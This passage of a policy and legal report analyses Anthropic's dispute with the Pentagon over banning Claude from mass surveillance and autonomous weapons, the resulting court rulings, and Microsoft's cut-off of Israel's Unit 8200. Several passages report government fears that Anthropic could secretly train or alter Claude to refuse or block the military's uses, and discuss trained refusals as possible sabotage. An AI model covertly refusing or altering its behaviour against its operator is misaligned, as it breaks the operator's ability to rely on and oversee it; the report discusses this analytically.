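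Albergotti published the story three days before Hegseth announced the designation, so Michael did not invent it for the lawsuit. But it comes from one side of a bitter dispute, and Anthropic denies asking for an approval role in the Pentagon's decisions. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict the chain of operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Amodei might have given a clumsy answer in the meeting and a better one in the drafts, but Anthropic's flat denial makes that explanation unlikely.

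The story mattered because Michael used it to support the charge that Anthropic wanted power over operations. In the memo that justified the designation, he wrote that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, repeated the phrase at an appeals court hearing and that Anthropic's lawyer disputed it. The district court described the alleged telephone arrangement as an offer to permit an exception. Both descriptions make some sense. An exception relaxes a ban, but if the customer has to request it each time, the supplier gets a say in decisions it would otherwise never hear about.

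The Pentagon objected to case-by-case approval. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. This resembles the usual argument for rules, that people need to know in advance what is allowed. Taken alone, it would favour a flat ban over approval by telephone, because commanders can plan around a ban by using another system. But the Pentagon rejected both and wanted no limit beyond the law.

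### Why Anthropic could not enforce its terms

"Veto" is also misleading because Anthropic's limits were "purely contractual" and gave it no technical way to stop an operation. Anthropic handed over a model to the Pentagon or a defence contractor. Once the model was running on military systems, the company could not see the prompts, change the model, push out an update or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before approving it for use.

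If a unit had used Claude to compile files on a million Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only from an insider. Its remedies, such as complaining to the contractor or declining to supply the next model, would have been slow. The prohibition would therefore have depended on users choosing to follow it.

Anthropic had some influence before delivery because it could train a model to refuse certain requests. An official complained to Axios about the prospect of Claude unexpectedly blocking some applications, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral judgements. A trained refusal would enforce a red line more directly than a contract can, but the customer could see it as sabotage, especially if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

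Anthropic's best defence in court was that it had no access to the model the military was using, so it could not interfere with an operation. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions in its terms during the negotiations, but without access it cannot know whether they held in practice.

### A raid in Venezuela and targets in Iran

Two military operations show how much the terms allowed. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti cites people familiar with the matter who say Claude played some part in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, the defence software company. People were shot during the raid, but this breached neither prohibition, because soldiers carried out the raid and its target was not the American public.

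A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval. Palantir then alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside of "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". In his memo, Michael held what seems to be the same episode against the company, writing that its leaders had "questioned" a use that their terms clearly permitted. The district court noted that the record didn't show whether the question concerned Claude's abilities, the morality of the operation or something else. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

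A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has to ask somebody. If the official's account is right, a single question to a business partner alarmed the Pentagon. Other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask, and then they would not know whether even a clear prohibition was being followed.

Claude also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, the descendant of the Project Maven work that Google gave up in 2018. Citing the Washington Post, McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that Maven used large amounts of classified data to identify and prioritize targets in real time during the war with Iran. The military kept using Claude there after the designation because it had no replacement ready.

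Ranking targets comes close to what the weapons ban prohibits but does not necessarily breach it. According to an article in Scientific American, Claude summarises information for the Pentagon but cannot pull a trigger. If an officer approves each strike on Maven's list, a person has formally made the decision, however quickly. Like the hypothetical clause on "meaningful human control", the ban does not specify how much thought the officer must give each target, so Claude could come very close to choosing targets without anyone amending the terms.

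According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If so, the strike would not have been lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not check this for itself.

### A firm line or a short contest

The prohibitions may have survived because there were only two and both were absolute. They had been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning, and they outlasted most of the other restrictions, a threat to the company's business and a three-day deadline. A vaguer promise of responsible use would have been easier to give up, because Amodei could have accepted the Pentagon's wording and said that the promise still stood, whereas everyone would have noticed if he had dropped a ban on a named practice.

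But the restrictions that Anthropic dropped were also on a list of forbidden uses. If categorical wording had been enough to preserve a limit, more of them should have lasted. Anthropic probably kept the two it cared about most, and its leaders' convictions may explain its refusal to drop them better than the wording does. Cutting the list to two could still have helped by making it obvious to employees and rivals what a further concession would mean.

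The other possible explanation is that the dispute ended before the prohibitions had time to drift. The Pentagon made one sweeping demand and then broke off the relationship, rather than spending years asking for small exceptions, each a little larger than the last. Anthropic's prohibitions have survived the equivalent of one annual review. In the earlier illustration, a flat rule would probably survive one such review but had only about an even chance of surviving three.

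There are signs that the two prohibitions might have softened. Anthropic was willing to exempt missile defence, and its main argument about weapons depended on what Claude could do at the time. Talks also continued after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Five days later, on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he had seen the latest draft and thought "we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal designation letter later that day. The district court thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company in public.

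"Very close" could mean that either Michael or Amodei had changed position. If Michael was ready to accept both prohibitions as they stood, Anthropic's position was even firmer than it looked. If Amodei had accepted a qualifier, such as the word "intentionally" that OpenAI published two days earlier, the surveillance ban would have become easier to get around.

The second reading seems stronger on the question of gradual erosion. Anthropic showed that a company can refuse a direct demand from its largest kind of government customer, despite serious consequences. It never had to show that, after many small requests, it could refuse one more from a customer that was otherwise happy and on a network where it could not see what happened to the earlier ones.

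### Claude leaves the Pentagon

Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon's order suggested. In early March the Pentagon told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Before the break, an official had conceded to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

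On September 10, shortly after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on any single model. The courts disagreed about the designations. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. In October the BBC reported that the Pentagon's use of Claude had ended.

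The break may not have covered every part of the Pentagon. The district court cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company first offered for defensive cybersecurity. But Anthropic's two prohibitions no longer restrict anyone on Maven, where officers now rank targets with models from suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" terms.

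## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause and the price of refusing it

Anthropic's two prohibitions conflicted with a rule set by its customer, the Pentagon. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum in which he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In it, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, according to the August 27 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Suppliers had until July to accept.

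The "any lawful use" clause gives contracting officers a bright-line rule: they check whether it is in the contract and don't have to judge whether a supplier's own limits are reasonable. Hegseth also treated the clause as a red line, saying that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver". But for the people who use the model, what counts as "lawful" is a matter of judgment for the Pentagon's own lawyers, who often decide in secret. A supplier that signs therefore can't know in advance which uses they will allow.

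The Pentagon also faced a slippery slope, because a concession to one supplier would give the others a reason to ask for the same. If eight suppliers each kept five restrictions, officers would have to track forty clauses and check them again whenever they moved a task from one model to another. Accepting no restrictions beyond the law is an easy position for a customer to hold, much as "no gas" was for the armies Schelling described.

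xAI accepted the clause for classified work in February, while Anthropic was still negotiating. OpenAI and Google followed, with added wording on surveillance and weapons. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Anthropic was not on the list. Each acceptance made it cheaper for the Pentagon to enforce its rule against a company that refused.

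### Who should decide

Hegseth's main argument was that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, put the point more carefully. He said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

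Amodei had already agreed that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. He and Hegseth disagreed about whether withholding a product for two particular uses is a military decision. A company that won't make cluster bombs has not decided whom the air force may attack. Thayer answers that withdrawing a tool the military already relies on is different from never selling it. The history partly supports both sides. The Pentagon knew about the two prohibitions when it adopted Claude, but it had no replacement ready when it cut Anthropic off.

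The Pentagon's other argument is that a supplier's limits can endanger operations even when the supplier acts in good faith. Suppose an intelligence unit has forty minutes to find out who has been in contact with a bomber. The phone records include thousands of Americans, and the duty lawyer can't tell whether the supplier would call the search "mass surveillance". The unit may lose time, or give up a search that the law allows. Vague limits do create this risk. A more precise definition would reduce it, and the "any lawful use" clause removes it by removing the limit.

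Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Agencies could already buy Americans' data from brokers, but the cost of labour limited what they could do with it. If an analyst needs five hours to compile a file on one person from commercial records, files on 330 million Americans would take 1.65 billion hours, or a year's work for 825,000 analysts. If a model can compile each file for ten cents, all of them would cost $33 million. These figures are invented, but they show how AI can make a once impossible programme affordable without any change in the law.

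The government can fairly answer that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and that nobody elected Anthropic to do it. But Anthropic could only decide what its own product would do, and the Pentagon used its freedom to buy another one.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government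 lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dropped all Anthropic products, and the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

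Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". On that estimate, refusing would cost the company at least ten times the value of its $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic made the estimate while seeking relief in court, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, gave that growth little weight because she had suspended the measures on March 26.

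### Two laws with different definitions

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress wrote after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems, and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define a supply chain risk similarly, but with two important differences.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
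|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "manipulate" a product |
| Court that reviewed it | the federal district court in San Francisco | the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | unlawful, August 27, 2026 | upheld 2-1, September 25, 2026 |

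The case for the section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the talks. He dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

### Judge Lin: unlawful retaliation

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. She read that law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had put its restrictions in writing rather than hiding what its product would do.

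The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company a high-level security clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael also complained repeatedly in his memo about Anthropic's statements to the press.

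The government's technical case changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not reach a deployed model, he wrote only about the risk in future versions. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

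Lin's order left the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and did not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts. Under her ruling, a company that refuses the clause can lose the Pentagon as a customer, but the government may not also punish it for explaining the refusal in public.

### The D.C. Circuit: motive does not matter

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war.

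Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its main passages. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny some of its functions. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law is narrower.

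Most AI developers would fit this reading of the 2018 Act, because they all train their models and most train them to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but this also describes the models that replaced Claude. On the majority's view, suppliers depend a good deal on the Secretary choosing not to use a power that could cover them too.

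The two courts also disagreed about the cause of the designation. Katsas attributed it to Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", and so found no punishment for speech. His account fits the ultimatum, which Hegseth tied only to the clause. Lin's account better explains the breadth of the February 27 measures, since a mortgage regulator doesn't need a clause about military operations. The courts were reviewing different decisions, so both could be right. Hegseth may have wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the Pentagon may also have been willing to exclude any supplier that refused its terms.

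### Why the judges accepted a "clean break"

The Pentagon could have taken a narrower measure, such as barring Claude only from work close to the two prohibitions or testing new versions before installing them. The majority held that Hegseth could instead make a "clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use by every prime contractor.

A ban is much quicker to apply than case-by-case review, which is the familiar economic argument for rules. Suppose 300 contractors each use Claude in ten ways on Pentagon work. If each use takes eight hours to review, reviewing them all takes 24,000 hours, about twelve years of one person's working time, and the contractors will have found new uses before the review ends. But a ban also stops contractors from using Claude for tasks like proofreading maintenance manuals.

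The majority's reasoning makes sense if the risk comes from the supplier. Anthropic trains every version, so distinguishing between uses would not remove the danger that a future version might be less willing to help. The objection is that the Pentagon already had a check on new versions. Lin found that it tested each new model before use and controlled when to install it. She also found no evidence in the section 3252 record that officials had considered any less intrusive measure. The D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary more discretion than Lin did to judge the risks of a new technology.

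Anthropic wanted two flat exclusions so that nobody would have to argue about each case. The Pentagon said this endangered operations, then excluded Anthropic altogether, partly because it also wanted to avoid examining each case. The court accepted that as reasonable.

### The dissent and the next supplier

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same definition more narrowly. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant the Act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

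She also argued that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier whose model runs in many military systems would be under more pressure to agree, because it has more to lose from exclusion. Even if nobody mentions the Anthropic case, the supplier's negotiators will know about it if the Pentagon later asks them to drop a filter or accept a broader reading of "surveillance".

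An invented example shows how much the rulings change the calculation. A supplier earns $100 million a year directly from the Pentagon and $400 million from contractors that use its model in Pentagon work. It values keeping its limit on military use at $250 million a year, mostly because staff and other customers would leave if it gave way. If refusing would cost only the $100 million direct contract, the supplier keeps the limit. If refusing could also lead to a designation that ends all the contractor business, it could lose $500 million. It will then give way if it thinks the chance of designation is above 37.5%, because $100 million plus 37.5% of $400 million is $250 million.

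Anthropic may lose more business than the law requires, because cautious contractors may avoid its products even where they are allowed to use them. In the California case, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

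A supplier might refuse quietly, as Google did in the drone-swarm contest, with no known penalty. Silence might have spared Anthropic too on Lin's account of events, but not on Katsas's, because he held that the refusal alone was enough. The safest course under the September ruling may be to settle the question before the military depends on the product, either by accepting the clause or by staying out of the market. If the companies with the firmest limits stay out, the Pentagon will buy from those with the weakest limits.

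### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also says the Pentagon skipped the advance notice Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic later got the Pentagon's reasons, replied to them and lost. Critics of the ruling have focused on the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

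The court had not announced a decision on the petition by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will stay in force until the court rules, unless the judges suspend it. A supplier negotiating with the Pentagon in the meantime has to plan for the September decision.

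### Putting the limits into statute

Congress could make much of this dispute unnecessary by banning the uses that companies object to. Because the clause permits only lawful uses, a ban would narrow every supplier's contract at once, without renegotiation. No company would have to refuse those uses itself, and none could win business by agreeing to them when its rivals won't.

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, carry out mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions closely match the ones Anthropic refused to drop. In late April, when Google signed its classified contract, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI.

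An older bill addresses part of the surveillance problem with a clearer rule. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data from brokers when they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to get it. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. An official can tell fairly easily whether an agency bought a set of phone locations, but it is harder to say when analyzing them becomes "mass" surveillance.

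Congress is most likely to set limits on weapons through the annual defence bill, because it has passed one every year for more than six decades. So far it has used these bills mainly to get information. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous systems. These requirements help legislators notice when limits weaken, but the Pentagon can still loosen the directive as long as it reports the change.

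Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings, demand the secret contracts and attach limits to the next defence bill. President Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of each house. Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill for 2021 with the votes of many Republicans, but they may not vote against him over limits that the Pentagon opposes.

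A statute's wording could also weaken it. A ban on autonomous killing "without appropriate human judgement" would turn the Pentagon's existing standard into law and let the Pentagon continue to decide what is appropriate. Allowing the Secretary to waive the ban in an emergency would also let the Secretary decide what counts as an emergency. A firm rule, such as requiring a named officer to approve every strike, would leave less room for interpretation, but Congress itself would have to write the exception for missile defence.

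## Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit: a ban enforced against a customer

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit, after finding support for parts of a press report on the mass surveillance of Palestinians. Anthropic, by contrast, could not switch off a model once the military was running it, although the Pentagon accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have turned down some military work, but none of them is known to have cut off a military customer for breaking the company's terms.

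### What Unit 8200 kept on Azure

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military agency that intercepts communications, much as the NSA does for the United States. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that the unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since 2022. The newspaper investigated with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

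Israel had long intercepted Palestinian calls, but it used to choose in advance whom to record. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects, while Azure had room for those of millions. The unit typically kept recordings for about a month, so an officer who became interested in someone could listen to that person's earlier calls. Sources from the unit said officers used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza and find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis.

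By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Later reports put the call archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the same rate.

According to Microsoft's record of a meeting in late 2021, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested that the unit start by moving certain workloads to Azure and "gradually" work towards 70% of its data. Microsoft says Nadella attended for ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. Engineers from both sides then worked together daily on security for the unit's part of Azure. The unit apparently never asked Microsoft to change its terms or grant an exception, so if the reports are right, the limit weakened only because Microsoft didn't enforce it.

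### A principle clearer than the contract

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) added that the company had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades and that its standard terms prohibited such use, though the published terms are less direct.

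| Where the limit appears | What it forbids | How it fits an archive of a population's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's statement | facilitating "mass surveillance of civilians" | clearly covers it |
| Acceptable Use Policy, for all online services | illegal use, or use "to violate the rights of others" | depends on which laws and rights count |
| Code of conduct for AI services, April 2025 | "unlawful" surveillance, and ongoing surveillance of a person without consent | covers AI analysis of the calls, but not plain storage |

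Microsoft's policy for all online services doesn't mention surveillance, and the Israeli military says it complies with international law. Microsoft's code for AI services, by contrast, is too strict. Read literally, it would stop an intelligence agency from using AI to follow a single suspected bomber, because the suspect is unlikely to have consented. Microsoft sells AI services to the Israeli defence ministry, so it almost certainly isn't applying the consent requirement literally.

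The principle Microsoft enforced was therefore simpler than its contract terms. What counts as "mass" is a matter of degree, as in Anthropic's prohibition, but recording most of a population is an extreme case.

Microsoft wrote these terms alone, and customers of its AI services must follow the latest version of the code. The company can withdraw access "at Microsoft's sole discretion", although it promises in its general policy to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary. Google and Amazon gave up much of this freedom in Project Nimbus by agreeing not to deny service to particular Israeli government bodies. Microsoft described its own dealings with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship".

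### Two reviews

Months before The Guardian's article, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, according to a later Fortune report. Microsoft reviewed its records, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. On May 15, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It warned that it could not see activity on customers' own servers or on the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. These gaps don't explain why it missed the archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers.

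On August 15, nine days after The Guardian's article, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, saying the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations". On September 25, Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. It continued to sell software, cloud services, AI translation and cybersecurity help to the ministry.

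Smith did not name the unit or say what the files contained. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article reprinted by the Irish Examiner, cites people familiar with the discussions who said the company had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, so in effect the company acted on strong suspicion and put the burden of proof on the customer.

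### Why Microsoft did not see it

Microsoft's second principle is that it does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. Neither its staff nor Covington opened the ministry's files. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that promise. Microsoft had the data in its own buildings but had promised not to read it, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude because the model ran on military systems.

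Even so, the second review found its evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Much of this material must have existed in May, when the first review found nothing.

An invented example shows how much a supplier can learn from the size of an archive alone. Suppose an agency intercepts half an hour of calls per person per day and keeps them for 30 days. At The Guardian's ratio of storage to audio, the calls of 20,000 suspects would take up about 17 terabytes, and those of five million people about 4,300 terabytes. A large archive doesn't prove mass surveillance, because satellite images could fill the same space. But a supplier could easily apply a rule that required it to question the customer about any archive above, say, 100 terabytes, without listening to any calls.

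Some employees probably knew more than the reviewers. The leaked documents suggest Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including veterans of Unit 8200, seem to have known what the project was for. One source thought the purpose was obvious, because the unit had told Microsoft it was running out of room for audio files. Microsoft says it was never aware of the surveillance.

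In *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported that senior managers were concerned some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. The inquiry examined conflicts between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the army after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. Employees with Israeli security clearances may also have been unable to tell their managers everything they knew. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon could face similar conflicts.

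### Journalists and employees

The journalists had sources that Microsoft lacked, including officers in the unit. Smith thanked The Guardian for reporting based partly on people outside the company "that had information we could not access".

Current and former employees had been protesting since at least 2024 through a group called No Azure for Apartheid. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May 2025, and in August protesters occupied Smith's office. Police then made arrests and Microsoft dismissed employees, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse*. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares had asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI.

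These campaigns made the issue harder to ignore, but the group couldn't inspect the archive. The leaked documents and the officers' accounts gave Microsoft something specific to check. Enforcing a limit this way was slow and relied on luck. The system had been running for about three years, and the story depended on intelligence officers being willing to talk about their own unit. If all of a unit's members approved of its work, that work might never come to light.

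### The customer moves its data

CBS News, citing The Guardian's sources, reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the August article. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the article, so the unit had plenty of time to prepare. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to The Guardian, and the digital rights group EFF says Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information.

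Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data and that the military's operations had suffered no damage. They had an interest in saying so, but nothing public suggests that the surveillance stopped. The military may not have needed another supplier. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would keep the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

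If Microsoft had cut off the unit on August 7, it might have done so before the archive was moved. But it would have been acting on a newspaper article, against an agency that says it uses such data to prevent attacks. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, urges companies to be extremely careful before denying a security agency access to data it has stored with them. If such cut-offs become common, agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

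Berger still thinks suppliers can be a useful check on surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and agencies are poor at restraining themselves. The Microsoft case gives this argument limited support, since a supplier can refuse to take part but can do little to restrain a customer that can switch to another supplier.

### Wording, publicity or price

Publicity best explains when Microsoft acted. Microsoft says its principle is decades old, yet the system ran from 2022 until the Guardian described it. Publicity had not been enough in the spring, however, when the Associated Press linked Azure to mass surveillance. The Guardian's later article identified a unit, a location and a quantity of data, which Microsoft could compare with its own records.

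The wording of Microsoft's rules probably mattered once the company had that evidence. Sources in the same article said officers used the calls to plan air strikes, which may have been a second breach. Microsoft's code for AI services bans any use that "can inflict harm on individuals", and a senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. Smith's announcement dealt only with surveillance. An archive of a population's phone calls is hard to describe as anything but mass surveillance, while a ban on harm is almost impossible to apply to an army as written. A link to air strikes may also have been harder to prove. Storage records can reveal a huge archive, but Microsoft would have had to read its customer's files to connect a recording to a particular bomb.

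Enforcing the ban cost Microsoft little. In 2023 the company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million would be $180 million a year, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue of roughly $280 billion, and Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry. Israel also couldn't shut Microsoft out of the company's home market, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic. The small sum helps explain why Microsoft could afford to act, but the sum had been just as small during the years when Microsoft did nothing. Internal documents had called the partnership "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure, but after August 2025 it threatened the brand.

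Microsoft may also have worried about legal risk, though it has not given this as a reason. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

Microsoft would probably have left the services running if the article had not been published. A vaguer principle would have made it easier for the company to announce new safeguards and keep the customer.

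### Changes in 2026

In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks work (The National, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review*, 2026). The inquiry ended in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, reassess sensitive projects when circumstances change, and give clearer guidance to employees with foreign security clearances. It had already set up a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. These steps could alert headquarters to a breach sooner. Microsoft also plans to re-examine what triggers extra checks, but the summary doesn't specify any triggers, such as an amount of storage.

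A month earlier, Microsoft had announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Local media linked the departure to violations of the company's ethics code. The summary does not mention the departure. In August 2026, organisers of the protests were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

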